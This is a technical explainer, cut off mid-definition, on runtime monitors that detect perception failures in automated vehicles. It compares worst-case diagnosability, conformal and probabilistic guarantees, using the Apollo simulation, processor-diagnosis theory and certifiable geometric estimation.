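# Detecting perception failures at runtime: what guarantees for safety monitors can and cannot promise

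## What a perception monitor does and what a guarantee about it says

Self-driving cars and mobile robots rely on a perception system, the hardware and software that turn sensor data into a description of their surroundings. The description might include a truck ahead, a pedestrian at the kerb or a lane that bends left. The system makes mistakes, and a car that acts on one may hit something. A runtime monitor is a program that checks the perception system's outputs during operation and raises an alarm when they appear wrong. The alarm sets off a fallback, a safe action such as slowing down, stopping or handing control to a person.

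Researchers have proved quite different guarantees about how well such monitors can work, and it is easy to mistake a weaker guarantee for a stronger one.

### A car with three kinds of sensor

For example, *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2023) describes a monitor fitted to a simulated car. The car runs Apollo Auto, an open-source driving program from the Chinese company Baidu. One module detects obstacles in camera images, another uses lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and a third uses radar, which measures it with radio waves. A fourth module, sensor fusion, merges their three lists of obstacles into one.

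Each of the four lists can be wrong in three ways. It can omit a real obstacle or include one that doesn't exist (misdetection), put an obstacle more than 2.5 metres from its true place (misposition), or give it the wrong label, such as "car" for a cyclist (misclassification). That makes twelve possible faults. Each module can also have a fault of its own, such as the camera module receiving an image unlike anything in its training data, which brings the total to sixteen. A fault is a specific way in which a module or its output is wrong at a given moment, and each one is either active or inactive. The state of the whole perception system at one moment is therefore a row of sixteen zeros and ones, with 65,536 possible values.

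Fault detection means deciding whether the row contains any ones, while fault identification means deciding where they are, which is harder and often more useful. As Antonante and colleagues point out, misplacing a car on the far side of a divided highway matters less than failing to see a pedestrian in front of the bumper, and a monitor that only detects faults cannot distinguish these failures.

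The monitor uses diagnostic tests that return PASS or FAIL. Each of the six pairs of obstacle lists has one test for each of three types of error, which makes eighteen tests. The test for misdetections counts the obstacles that each list contains in the area both sensors cover, and returns FAIL if the counts differ. The other two tests match the obstacles in the two lists, then one compares their positions and the other compares their labels. The eighteen results together are called the syndrome. The monitor infers the faults from the syndrome using a diagnostic graph, which links each test to the faults it bears on.

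These tests are useful but can miss errors. If the camera module overlooks a pedestrian and reports a nonexistent object in the same frame, its count still matches the lidar's. If the camera and lidar modules both overlook the same pedestrian, the test that compares them passes.

### Misses and false alarms

A monitor can fail in two directions. Its miss rate is the share of real faults for which it raises no alarm, and its false alarm rate is the share of fault-free cases in which it raises one anyway:

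miss rate = P(no alarm | fault), false alarm rate = P(alarm | no fault).

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, use the same pair of quantities for systems that warn of dangerous situations, such as another car getting too close. They call a warning system ε-safe if it warns in at least a fraction 1 − ε of dangerous situations. They also note that a system that warns all the time is ε-safe for every ε, but undesirable. A miss rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate.

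*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes a monitor's two errors in terms of safety and availability. It penalises the monitor for perception errors it fails to catch, and treats a needless intervention as the loss of a working component. On the road, that intervention may be a full stop in traffic. Even a low false alarm rate can produce frequent alarms. If a monitor checks outputs ten times a second and has a false alarm rate of 1 percent, an hour of faultless driving will produce about 360 alarms, or one every ten seconds on average.

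### How working software gives wrong answers

Engineers have long known how to detect a dead sensor or a crashed program, but perception faults can be harder to detect because nothing has to break. Most modern perception modules are neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples. A network can execute every instruction correctly on healthy hardware and still fail to detect a pedestrian because the scene differs from its examples. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) starts from a controller that is provably safe with perfect perception, and notes that the proof no longer guarantees the car's safety once a neural network supplies the perception. If a lane detector errs in fog, for example, the controller can steer the car out of its lane.

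A monitor that looked only for broken components would have found little wrong with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, because the fault was in the design. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found no defect in any major mechanical system that could have affected the car's performance. The automated driving system, which had lidar, radar and cameras, first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash. It classified her first as a vehicle, then also as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. Marquette University Law School's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunctions May Not Be So Complicated After All* (2020) quotes the agency's finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software assigned a goal to pedestrians in crosswalks but not to those elsewhere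 on the road, and she was crossing where there was no crosswalk.

Antonante and colleagues count wrong outputs from working software as faults, and this wider sense is the one that matters for perception. EU law defines the term differently. In the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles, a fault is "an abnormal condition that can cause a failure". Missed detections, fog and low sun come under a separate heading, operational safety, which covers hazards "without system faults". The regulation requires the driving system to diagnose its own faults and failures. Read literally, that duty does not cover working software that misses a pedestrian in fog, although other clauses require the vehicle to detect collision risks and to recognise when it has left its permitted conditions. The European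 Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026 but left these definitions unchanged.

In a simulator, a monitor can compare the perception system's list of obstacles with the obstacles that are really there, because the simulator put them there. On the road, no list of the real obstacles exists. A device that could supply one would be a better perception system than the one on board, and the car should use it directly. Luo and colleagues explain a further problem with warnings about danger, which is that whether a situation ends badly depends on what happens after the warning has to be issued.

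So monitors rely on indirect evidence, such as whether sensors agree. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts other evidence into three kinds: whether the vehicle is within the operating conditions its designers intended, whether an input looks unlike the training data, and whether the network's internal activity or output looks abnormal. None of these shows directly whether the network is wrong, because it may handle an unfamiliar image well and fail on a familiar one.

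### Five kinds of guarantee

A monitor works from indirect evidence, so any guarantee about it depends on assumptions about how that evidence relates to the faults. The table states one guarantee of each common kind for the monitor in the example car. The numbers are illustrative, not results for Apollo Auto.

| Kind of guarantee | The sentence |
|---|---|
| Worst case | If at most two of the sixteen faults are active, and every test behaves as its model states, the monitor names exactly the active faults. |
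| Average error | With 95 percent confidence over the data used to check it, the monitor makes on average at most 0.7 mistakes per moment about the sixteen faults. |
| Marginal | When the next fault occurs, the monitor misses it with a probability of at most 5 percent, averaged over driving conditions. |
| Conditional | When the next fault occurs, that probability is at most 5 percent in fog, at most 5 percent at night, and at most 5 percent in every other condition. |
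| Hourly rate | Faults that the monitor misses cause at most one death in ten million hours of operation. |

The worst-case sentence describes what Antonante and colleagues call a k-diagnosable set of tests, here with k equal to two. The marginal sentence is typical of conformal calibration, which sets the alarm threshold from labelled examples. The hourly figure comes from the EU regulation, which mentions 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour as an indicative criterion for bringing automated vehicles to market. That criterion applies to the whole driving system, and manufacturers may use other measures.

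The conditional guarantee implies the marginal one, because a rate that stays below 5 percent everywhere also averages below 5 percent. Almost none of the other guarantees imply one another, and a few hypothetical examples show why.

A monitor can have a low average error even if it misses every fault. If one fault is active in one of every hundred moments and the other ninety-nine are clean, a monitor that never raises an alarm makes 0.01 mistakes per moment on average, but its miss rate is 100 percent. Its average error is even lower when faults are rarer.

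The marginal guarantee does limit misses, but its 5 percent is an average over conditions and over the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. An engineer with an unlucky set may end up with a monitor that misses 8 percent of dangerous cases, and the guarantee is still true. Showing with high confidence that one finished monitor misses under 5 percent takes more data. Luo and colleagues observe that thirty dangerous cases, all caught, are not enough. A monitor whose true miss rate is exactly 5 percent would catch thirty independent cases in a row about 21 percent of the time.

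A marginal guarantee, which averages over all conditions, can also hide complete failure in one of them. Suppose 2 percent of all faults occur in dense fog, and the monitor misses all of those but only 3 percent of the rest. Its overall miss rate is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.03, or 4.9 percent, so it still satisfies a guarantee of missing at most 5 percent of faults. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give a medical example in which a doctor's predictions are right for 95 percent of patients but wrong for every patient under 25. They also recall a theorem that blocks the obvious remedy, a separate guarantee for every condition. Without assumptions about how the data arise, a method that guarantees its prediction intervals at every value of a continuous input must make those intervals infinitely wide on average. A monitor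 with such a guarantee would, roughly, have to sound its alarm almost all the time.

Separate guarantees are possible for a short list of conditions chosen in advance. Luo and colleagues build on a method that sorts cases into these categories and gives a guarantee for each. Engineers can get a guarantee for fog, for example, if they list it as a category and collect enough faults in fog, but they cannot get one for an unlisted condition.

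Even a guarantee of at most 5 percent mistakes in every condition is much weaker than the worst-case guarantee, which allows none. But the worst-case guarantee covers only what its fault model allows, and a limit of two faults is stricter than it sounds. In the model that Antonante and colleagues used for their car, a module counts as faulty whenever its output is, so a single faulty output means two faults. If the camera and lidar modules miss the same pedestrian, there are already four faults before sensor fusion. The guarantee then no longer applies, and it includes no estimate of how often this happens.

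A monitor's miss rate alone does not determine the hourly rate of deaths. If dangerous faults occur once in 100 hours and the monitor misses 5 percent of them, it misses one every 2,000 hours. To stay within one death in ten million hours, no more than one in 5,000 of those misses can be fatal. The fraction that are fatal depends on traffic, speed and the rest of the car. Meeting the hourly target also does not show that the monitor works, because a car whose perception hardly ever fails could meet it with a monitor that misses every fault.

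The probability of a miss on the next case also leaves open whether misses cluster. If a hundred cars in one city each face one fault a day with a 5 percent chance of a miss, the operator might see about five scattered misses every day, or a hundred at once on one day in twenty. Both patterns fit the same marginal guarantee. Luo and colleagues argue that the difference matters little to a single driver, who will rarely meet more than one dangerous failure, but more to a company with a large fleet. Failures were not highly correlated in the two real driving datasets they examined, which is encouraging, but the guarantee does not ensure that this will hold for other data.

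### What the data have to be like

All guarantees derived from labelled examples assume some resemblance between those examples and actual driving conditions. The usual textbook assumption is that the data are independent and identically distributed, which means that every case comes from the same source and knowing one tells you nothing further about the next. Consecutive video frames violate this assumption because a camera module that misses a pedestrian in one frame will probably miss the same pedestrian a tenth of a second later. A thousand frames of one street therefore hold much less information than a thousand frames of different streets.

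Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independent and identically distributed data. Data are exchangeable if shuffling their order leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so the values give no clue about which case came last. Suppose someone picks a city at random and then picks random moments of driving there. The moments are not independent, because each one gives a hint about which city it is, but every order of them is equally likely. Luo and colleagues describe a more practical case, in which calibration snippets come from many different scenes and the car later encounters several snippets of one new scene. Those later snippets resemble each other, but each one, taken singly, is exchangeable with the calibration set, which is enough for a marginal guarantee about each.

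Dirt building up on a camera lens over a week breaks exchangeability, because later images are blurrier than earlier ones and a shuffled sequence would be easy to spot. The next image is then likely to be worse than the calibration images, which is when the alarm threshold needs to be right.

Distribution shift is any difference between the conditions in which engineers trained or calibrated a system and those in which it operates, such as when a monitor calibrated in a dry, sunny city is used in one with snow. Dario and colleagues separate changes in the form of the data, such as weather, lighting or a new sensor, from changes in content, such as a kind of vehicle absent from training.

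A guarantee can still hold in a weaker form when conditions change, for example when it starts to snow. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) bound how much it weakens. The bound uses the total variation distance d, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one event. If the cases are independent, and every calibration example comes from a distribution at distance d from that of the new case, the probability of an error can exceed the promised level by at most 2d − d². With d = 0.02, a guaranteed maximum miss rate of 5 percent rises to about 9 percent. With d = 0.5, it rises to 80 percent, which is too weak a guarantee to be useful. *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) proves a bound with the same kind of penalty for a related method.

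The bound takes d as given, but an engineer who has never driven in the snow has no good way to know it. The loss can also be large in practice. In the 2022 work, standard conformal prediction fell far below its 90 percent target for long stretches of the Australian electricity use records.

### Proofs, experiments and records

A proof establishes that a certain error rate follows if certain assumptions hold. It is the only kind of evidence that can cover every case a fault model allows, but it cannot show that the model fits a particular street, which someone has to check by observation.

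In a controlled experiment, the experimenter knows the ground truth. In a simulator, for example, they can count every miss and false alarm, make the camera and lidar modules fail together, and observe how the monitor behaves when an assumption breaks. The results cover only the scenarios the experimenter thought to build.

Operational records come from real roads and include conditions nobody anticipated, but they mostly don't show what was actually there. A fault that the monitor missed and that hurt no one may leave no trace. Regulators have begun to ask for both test results and operational records. A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for driverless vehicles on June 24, 2026. The rules require manufacturers to argue that their system poses no unreasonable risk, to support the argument with credible testing, including in validated virtual environments, and to keep monitoring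 and reporting once the vehicles are in service, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

A guarantee stated as an hourly rate needs such records most and is the hardest to confirm with them. To show with 95 percent confidence that deaths occur no more than once in ten million hours, a fleet would have to drive about thirty million hours without a death. A thousand cars driving ten hours a day would take a little over eight years, and Antonante and colleagues note that such a count should restart with every software update.

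## How many faults redundant tests can identify with certainty

A worst-case guarantee follows from how the diagnostic tests overlap, so it requires no driving data. If a set of tests is k-diagnosable, a monitor can correctly identify all active faults when there are at most k of them. The value of k depends on which faults each test covers and on how unreliable a test can become when a fault it covers is active.

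### Processors that test one another

The idea comes from computer hardware. In *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, Preparata, Metze and Chien (1967) considered a machine of n units that test one another. A healthy unit's tests are always correct, a faulty unit's tests may return any result, and no outside check shows which units are faulty. Later authors call this the PMC model, after Preparata, Metze and Chien's initials.

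A 1966 report with the same authors and title gives the example of a ring of five units, in which each unit tests the next and unit 5 tests unit 1. Suppose only unit 1 is faulty. Unit 5's test returns FAIL, the tests by units 2, 3 and 4 return PASS, and unit 1's test of unit 2 could return either result. The results around the ring therefore include at least three passes in a row followed by a failure, and the unit that failed that test is the faulty one.

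Now suppose units 1 and 2 are both faulty. Unit 2's test of unit 3 is no longer reliable, but it may still return PASS. All five results can then be the same as before, in which case no procedure can tell the two situations apart.

Preparata and colleagues proved that identifying up to t faults from a single round of tests takes at least 2t + 1 units. With only 2t units, the machine could be split into two equal groups, where every test within a group returns PASS and every test between the groups returns FAIL. Either group could then be the faulty one. They also proved that each unit needs at least t others testing it, since otherwise the unit and all its testers could be faulty at once. Five units arranged in a ring can identify up to two faults if each unit tests the next two, which takes ten tests.

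A technician needs fewer tests if they only have to find one faulty unit, replace it and test again. The five-unit ring has enough tests for this when two units are faulty. Nobody can replace a car's camera module in traffic and repeat the test, so a perception monitor has to identify all the faults from one syndrome.

*Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems* (Hakimi and Amin, 1974) shows that these two requirements are sufficient if no two units test each other, and gives the exact conditions for the general case. Perception needs the general case because most of its tests compare two outputs, which tests both at once. The survey *Diagnosis in a Network of Processors* (Thulasiraman and Su) describes a version of the model for comparisons, in which a healthy unit and a faulty one always disagree, while two faulty units may or may not.

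*Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) applied the theory to robots. The processors in the original setting all do the same computation, so their answers are easy to compare. Perception modules produce different outputs at different rates, so a test has to use whatever information they have in common. For example, the map module can report the GPS as faulty if the GPS position falls on water. The diagnostic graphs in Antonante et al. (2023) track individual faults as well as modules, so they can represent an obstacle list with the right positions but the wrong labels. The graphs also include relations that engineers know in advance, such as the rule that a module with a faulty output is itself faulty.

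### How badly a test may behave

Each test has a scope, the set of faults it checks. A comparison of camera and lidar labels has two faults in its scope, camera misclassification and lidar misclassification. Antonante and colleagues define three deterministic models of what a test returns:

| Active faults in the scope | OR | Weak-OR | Weaker-OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | PASS | PASS | PASS |
| Some but not all | FAIL | FAIL | PASS or FAIL |
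| All | FAIL | PASS or FAIL | PASS or FAIL |

An OR test is the ideal, but it is hard to build. Two classifiers that learned from similar data may give a cyclist the same wrong label, and a comparison of their labels will then pass. The Weak-OR model allows for this. If a test has m faults in its scope and a of them are active, then

result = PASS if a = 0; FAIL if 0 < a < m; PASS or FAIL if a = m.

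In the 2022 preprint by Antonante and colleagues, this formula has PASS and FAIL swapped, so a fault-free system would fail its tests. The accompanying explanation matches the form given here, and the formula is correct in the published version.

All three models, and therefore any guarantees built on them, depend on the assumption that a test never returns FAIL when nothing in its scope is wrong. Under the Weak-OR model, a test may return either result when all the faults in its scope are active. If the scope contains only one fault, as with a check for unfamiliar images, the test may return either result whenever that fault is active. Such a check adds to the guarantee only if engineers can justify treating it as an OR test.

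### One syndrome, one explanation

A set of tests is k-diagnosable if no two different sets of at most k faults can produce the same syndrome. Let syn(A) be the set of all syndromes that a fault set A can produce. There may be several, because some tests can either pass or fail under the same faults.

**Lemma.** A set of tests is k-diagnosable exactly when, for every two different fault sets A and B with at most k faults each, syn(A) and syn(B) have no syndrome in common.

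**Proof.** Suppose A and B can both produce the syndrome z. A monitor that receives z has to give one answer, and this answer is wrong either when the faults are A or when they are B. The tests are therefore not k-diagnosable. Conversely, suppose no two such fault sets share a syndrome. Then every syndrome that can occur with at most k faults belongs to a single fault set, and a monitor can look up the right answer in a table. ∎

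The lemma applies to every algorithm that works from the syndrome alone, so neither a lookup table nor a neural network can resolve an ambiguous syndrome with certainty. Engineers who want a higher k have to add tests, improve the existing ones or rule out some combinations of faults in advance.

When each Weak-OR test covers two faults, fault sets A and B can share a syndrome unless some test must PASS under one set and FAIL under the other. This happens when one set contains neither of the test's two faults and the other contains exactly one. The monitor can therefore tell A from B only if some test pairs a fault that belongs to just one of the sets with a fault that belongs to neither.

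### Three detectors compared in pairs

Consider a camera, a lidar and a radar detector, each of which is either right or wrong about a pedestrian. Three Weak-OR tests compare them in pairs:

| Faulty detectors | Camera–lidar | Camera–radar | Lidar–radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | PASS | PASS | PASS |
| Camera | FAIL | FAIL | PASS |
| Lidar | FAIL | PASS | FAIL |
| Radar | PASS | FAIL | FAIL |
| Camera and lidar | either | FAIL | FAIL |
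| Camera and radar | FAIL | either | FAIL |
| Lidar and radar | FAIL | FAIL | either |
| All three | either | either | either |

The three single-fault rows differ from each other and from the fault-free row, so if exactly one detector is faulty, the monitor always identifies it. If two are faulty, the monitor can identify the working detector as faulty instead. For example, if the camera and lidar both miss the pedestrian, their comparison may pass while both comparisons with the radar fail, which is the same syndrome a faulty radar produces. A monitor that assumes at most one fault will then identify the radar as faulty, although only the radar detected the pedestrian. A car that responds by ignoring its radar would be less safe than a car with no monitor. If all three detectors miss the pedestrian, every test can pass.

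Faults are easier to detect than to identify. With one or two faulty detectors, at least two tests fail, so a monitor that raises an alarm at any FAIL always detects the problem. The three detectors therefore tolerate two faults for detection but only one for identification. More generally, n detectors compared in all pairs tolerate n − 1 faults for detection and (n − 1)/2, rounded down, for identification.

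The designer therefore has to choose a fallback. Stopping the car whenever any test fails protects against two faulty detectors, but it causes more stops than dropping the outvoted detector and driving on, which protects against only one. Thulasiraman and Su describe a compromise by Vaidya and Pradhan, whose schemes locate up to t faults and detect a larger number. Four detectors are enough for a small version. When all six pairs are compared, one faulty detector causes exactly three failed tests and two cause at least four. The monitor can then identify a single faulty detector and let the car drive on, or detect that two are faulty and stop the car, even though it may not be able to identify which two.

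All of this depends on how often detectors make the same mistake, which the proofs leave open.

### What the tests have to cover

Not every system can compare everything with everything. For N faults and Weak-OR tests that each cover two of them, Hakimi and Amin's general result gives three conditions for k-diagnosability:

1. k is at most (N − 1)/2.
2. Every fault is in the scope of at least k tests.
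3. For every whole number q from 0 to k − 1, and every group X of N − 2k + q faults, more than q faults outside X share a test with a member of X.

Condition 1 requires enough redundancy that inactive faults always outnumber active ones. Condition 2 requires enough comparisons for each fault, because if there are only a few, the other faults in them could all be active too. Condition 3 rules out systems that have plenty of tests overall but include a poorly connected part.

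If condition 3 fails because a group X has only q neighbours, meaning faults outside X that share a test with one of its members, then no test compares the remaining 2k − 2q faults with X. Splitting these faults into two halves and adding the q neighbours to each half gives two different fault sets of size k. Only the faults in X are inactive in both sets, and no test compares them with a fault that is active in only one set, so the two sets can share a syndrome.

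In their 2020 paper, Antonante and colleagues apply the original version of the theorem, in which modules test one another, to an example of a car's localisation system with eleven modules. The first two conditions would allow k = 2, but the system is only 1-diagnosable, so a designer who only counted tests would overestimate how many faults can be identified with certainty. Two modules estimate the car's absolute position, one from GPS and one from a detailed map. The only modules that test them are each other and the final module, which combines all the estimates. If the final module and one of these two are faulty, the other eight modules provide no evidence about which of the two it is.

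The 2020 paper presents the conditions as necessary and sufficient, while the 2023 paper states only that they are sufficient. The stronger claim is correct for pairwise Weak-OR tests, because if any condition fails, two fault sets of size at most k can produce the same syndrome.

### The smallest explanation

A k-diagnosable set of tests makes correct identification possible, but the monitor still needs a way to find the faults. Antonante and colleagues have it look for the smallest set of faults that could have produced the syndrome. Write fᵢ = 1 if fault i is active and fᵢ = 0 if it isn't. The monitor then solves this problem:

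minimise f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N

subject to:

- for every test, the observed result is one that these faults could have produced;
- every relation that the engineers know in advance holds.

If the tests are k-diagnosable and at most k faults are active, the smallest solution is always the true fault set. The true set satisfies all the constraints, so the smallest solution has no more faults than the true set, and therefore at most k. Both sets could have produced the observed syndrome, so by the lemma they are the same.

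With Weaker-OR tests, each failed test requires at least one active fault in its scope. Passed tests impose no constraint, because a test can pass whether or not its scope contains faults. In the three-detector example, if both comparisons with the radar fail, a single radar fault is the smallest explanation, so the monitor reports the radar as faulty. If all three comparisons fail, the smallest explanation is two faulty detectors, and any pair fits. A standard integer-programming solver will return only one of the three pairs. Constraint programming can list every possible explanation, which would at least show that the answer is ambiguous.

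This type of problem can be very slow to solve in the worst case, but perception systems are small enough that this doesn't matter. Solving it for the sixteen-fault driving graph took about 3 milliseconds on average. For t-diagnosable systems in the PMC model, Thulasiraman and Su cite an algorithm by Dahbura and Masson whose running time grows only as n to the power 2.5.

The method can still identify most fault states correctly when the number of active faults exceeds k. Antonante and colleagues generated a random 4-diagnosable graph with ten possible faults and Weak-OR tests, and tried every combination of faults with every syndrome. The method made no mistakes with fewer than four active faults. With more, it got fewer than two of the ten fault states wrong on average. That average weights every case equally, though, and dangerous combinations may be more common than others on the road.

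### What the guarantee covers in the driving example

For the simulated Apollo car, Antonante and colleagues report that the diagnostic graph is 5-diagnosable if its tests are OR tests, 3-diagnosable if they are Weak-OR tests and 0-diagnosable if they are Weaker-OR tests.

These numbers count faults, and each bad obstacle list counts as at least two, one for the list and one for its module. The 3-diagnosable graph therefore guarantees identification only when at most one of the four lists is bad.

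The lemma explains this limit. Misdetections in the camera and lidar lists can produce the same syndrome as misdetections in the radar and fused lists, and each explanation has four faults. With OR tests, three bad lists make every misdetection test fail whichever list is healthy, so the tests can't identify the healthy one. Three bad lists mean six faults, so the limit is five, which covers two bad lists.

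The Weak-OR guarantee covers only one bad list, which limits its usefulness because sensor fusion builds its list from the other three. If the camera reports an obstacle that isn't there and fusion copies it, two lists are bad and the guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee covers a sensor error that fusion corrects, or an error that fusion makes by itself, but not a sensor error that reaches the fused list.

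The result is worse for Weaker-OR tests, because every test may pass when a single fault is active. This gives the same syndrome as no fault, so by the lemma the monitor can't guarantee that it will identify, or even detect, one fault.

Unfortunately, the tests on the simulated car fit this model better than the Weak-OR one. The misdetection test only counts obstacles, so a missed pedestrian and an invented object can offset each other, and the test passes even when the lidar list is perfect. A Weak-OR test would always fail in that case. The position test can also miss a fault, because it fails only if two lists disagree by at least 2.5 metres, the same limit that defines a misplaced obstacle. If the camera is wrong by 3 metres and the lidar by 1 metre in the same direction, they differ by only 2 metres and the test passes.

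The position test can also fail without a fault. If the two lists' positions are off by 1.5 metres in opposite directions, neither counts as misplaced, but they are 3 metres apart and the test fails. This violates even the Weaker-OR model, which requires a PASS when there is no fault.

Antonante and colleagues used the Weaker-OR model for their deterministic monitor, so it had no worst-case guarantee in their experiments. It still identified about 91 percent of the individual fault states correctly in simulation. To establish a positive k, engineers would have to show that a comparison always fails when exactly one side is wrong. Matching obstacles one by one would come closer to this than counting them, but small errors on the healthy side can still hide an error on the other.

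### Combining several moments

A monitor can also combine test results from several moments. It stacks copies of the diagnostic graph, one layer for each moment, and adds tests that connect the layers, such as a check that an obstacle doesn't vanish between frames while it is still in view. Antonante and colleagues prove that this stack is at least as diagnosable as its least diagnosable layer. If the tests within each layer can identify up to k faults, and at most k faults are active in the whole stack, then no layer contains more faults than its own tests can identify. Stacking therefore never lowers k, and it can raise k only through the tests that connect the layers, because without them the layers provide no evidence about one another.

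The theorem treats each layer's copy of a fault as a separate fault, so a fault that lasts for ten frames counts ten times. In the driving graph, a camera that misses a pedestrian has two active faults in one frame, and four if it misses the pedestrian in both frames of a two-frame stack. The theorem guarantees only that this stack is at least 3-diagnosable under Weak-OR. That guarantee doesn't by itself cover the repeated miss, although analysing each frame separately would.

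In the localisation example, stacking helps to identify short bursts of faults. Three of the modules run a hundred times a second, and their graph is 1-diagnosable at any one moment. Antonante and colleagues stacked three moments, added tests between them and got a 3-diagnosable graph. A module that is faulty at all three moments counts as three faults, which is the limit. The stack can also identify the faults when all three modules fail at the same moment and work properly at the other two, which the graph for a single moment could not do.

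Stacking layers does not raise the limit for lasting faults. Under pairwise Weak-OR tests, a stack of K layers with N faults each can be at most (KN − 1)/2-diagnosable. If p faults persist throughout, they count as Kp, so p must be smaller than N/2, just as in a single layer. The added tests may not help with lasting faults either, because a comparison between a detector's current and previous outputs can pass when both are wrong, such as when the detector keeps missing the same parked truck.

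### Certifying a single estimate

A single module also has redundancy when it computes one geometric quantity from many measurements. For example, a neural network might mark the wheels and headlights of a car in front, and a second program might use these points to calculate the car's pose (its position and orientation). Some of the points will be badly wrong. These are called outliers, and the points whose errors stay below some limit c are called inliers.

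One robust method, consensus maximisation, looks for the pose that agrees to within c with as many measurements as possible. Finding the best pose can be extremely slow in the worst case. Faster methods, such as fitting poses to small random samples, may return a poor answer without warning.

Certifiable estimation also checks whether the answer is the best one. *Estimation Contracts for Outlier-Robust Geometric Perception* (Carlone, 2022) describes how this works for problems that minimise a cost, such as the number of rejected measurements. Let p\* be the lowest possible cost, which is unknown.

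1. The program drops some constraints to get an easier, convex problem, and finds its lowest cost m\*. Dropping constraints can only lower the minimum, so m\* ≤ p\*.
2. It adjusts the solution to make it a valid pose and calculates the cost p̂ of that pose. No valid pose can beat p\*, so p\* ≤ p̂.
3. It compares the two numbers it has. If p̂ = m\*, then both equal p\*, and the pose is the best possible. Otherwise, the cost is at most p̂ − m\* above the minimum.

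The two numbers coincide in many practical problems, and a robot can treat an estimate with more caution when they don't. This certificate can serve as a diagnostic test. A pass proves that the solver found the best solution, but a failure may only mean that the easier problem was too loose. By contrast, a Weaker-OR test is conclusive only when it returns FAIL, which proves that there is a fault.

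The best fit to the measurements can still be the wrong pose, so Carlone also looks for estimation contracts, which are conditions on the measurements that guarantee the estimate is close to the truth. For consensus maximisation with n measurements, let d be the smallest number of measurements that can determine the answer. When aligning two sets of 3D points, for example, d is 3, because three points that aren't in a line are enough. The contract requires at least (n + d)/2 inliers, and any d of them must be enough to determine the answer.

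If at least (n + d)/2 of the n measurements are inliers, the true pose agrees with at least that many. The estimated pose agrees with as many measurements as possible, so it must also agree with at least (n + d)/2. These two sets of measurements have at least d inliers in common, which fit both poses to within c. Those shared inliers determine the pose up to a margin that depends on the noise, so the two poses must be close. With 100 measurements and d = 3, the contract requires at least 52 inliers and allows up to 48 outliers.

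If t is the number of outliers, the condition is equivalent to n ≥ 2t + d. When d = 1, this gives the minimum of 2t + 1 that Preparata and colleagues found for processors. A geometric estimate needs a slightly larger majority because one sound measurement isn't enough to determine it.

When outliers are in the majority and agree with one another, the method can fail badly. Carlone gives the example of a robot that estimates its own motion from points in a camera image while a large object moves in front of it. Most of the points may lie on the object and be consistent with the same wrong estimate. The certificate can still pass, because that estimate is the best fit. Carlone proposes returning a short list of estimates, at least one of which is close to the truth with high probability, but the robot then needs another way to choose between them.

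These are worst-case limits. Scattered outliers that don't agree with one another are much less harmful, and estimators often succeed even when such outliers are in the majority. Carlone also proves contracts for the convex methods themselves, but mostly for versions that take too much computation to run in practice. Versions that take less computation do well in experiments. A robot has no direct way to check during operation that a contract holds, because it doesn't know how many of its measurements are inliers. A large group of measurements could agree because most of the measurements are sound, or because most of them came from the side of a passing truck.

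## What a bound on average error promises

A worst-case guarantee requires tests that return FAIL only when there is a fault, but the position test on the simulated Apollo car sometimes returns FAIL without one. Antonante and colleagues instead give each test a probability of being wrong. Any set of faults can then produce any syndrome, so the tests can't identify even one fault with certainty. Any guarantee has to come from measuring how often the monitor makes mistakes.

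### Tests that err at random

In their Noisy-OR model, each fault i in a test's scope has a detection probability dᵢ and a false alarm probability aᵢ. The test passes only if no fault sets it off. An active fault fails to set it off with probability 1 − dᵢ, and an inactive one with probability 1 − aᵢ, so

P(PASS) = product of (1 − dᵢ) over the active faults × product of (1 − aᵢ) over the inactive faults.

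For example, suppose a test compares the camera and lidar lists for missed obstacles, with d = 0.9 and a = 0.02 for both faults:

| Active faults | PASS | FAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 96.0% | 4.0% |
| One | 9.8% | 90.2% |
| Both | 1.0% | 99.0% |

The last row is unrealistic, because under Noisy-OR a second fault makes the test more likely to fail, even when both lists omit the same pedestrian. Antonante and colleagues point out that other probability models are possible. A model with a separate pass rate for each combination of faults could represent shared misses if the training data contained enough of them.

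### The most likely faults

To find the faults, the monitor turns the diagnostic graph into a factor graph, which gives every possible set of faults a score:

score = product over the tests of P(observed result | these faults) × product over the prior relations of how plausible these faults are.

The monitor reports the set with the highest score. Multiplying the test probabilities assumes that the tests err independently of one another once the faults are known.

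Suppose three detectors are each wrong 5 percent of the time, independently, and three tests like the one above compare them in pairs. The camera–lidar test passes and both tests involving the radar fail. A radar fault then scores about 1,800 times higher than simultaneous camera and lidar faults. But if the camera–lidar test passes half the time when both detectors are wrong, the correct ratio is only about 36. It falls further if the camera and lidar fail together more often than they would by chance.

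With sixteen faults, a computer could score all 65,536 combinations. Larger graphs need a faster method, so Antonante and colleagues used belief propagation, which passes numerical messages between neighbouring nodes of the graph. It finds the highest-scoring set of faults if the graph has no loops, and usually a good one if it does. The researchers learned the factors from labelled examples by adjusting them until the true faults scored higher than the alternatives. The resulting scores may not be accurate probabilities, so the monitor still has to be tested on new data.

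### From measured mistakes to a bound

Let h be the number of faults that the monitor gets wrong at one moment. Antonante and colleagues call a diagnostic graph (γ, p)-PAC-diagnosable under a given algorithm if

P(h ≤ γ) ≥ p.

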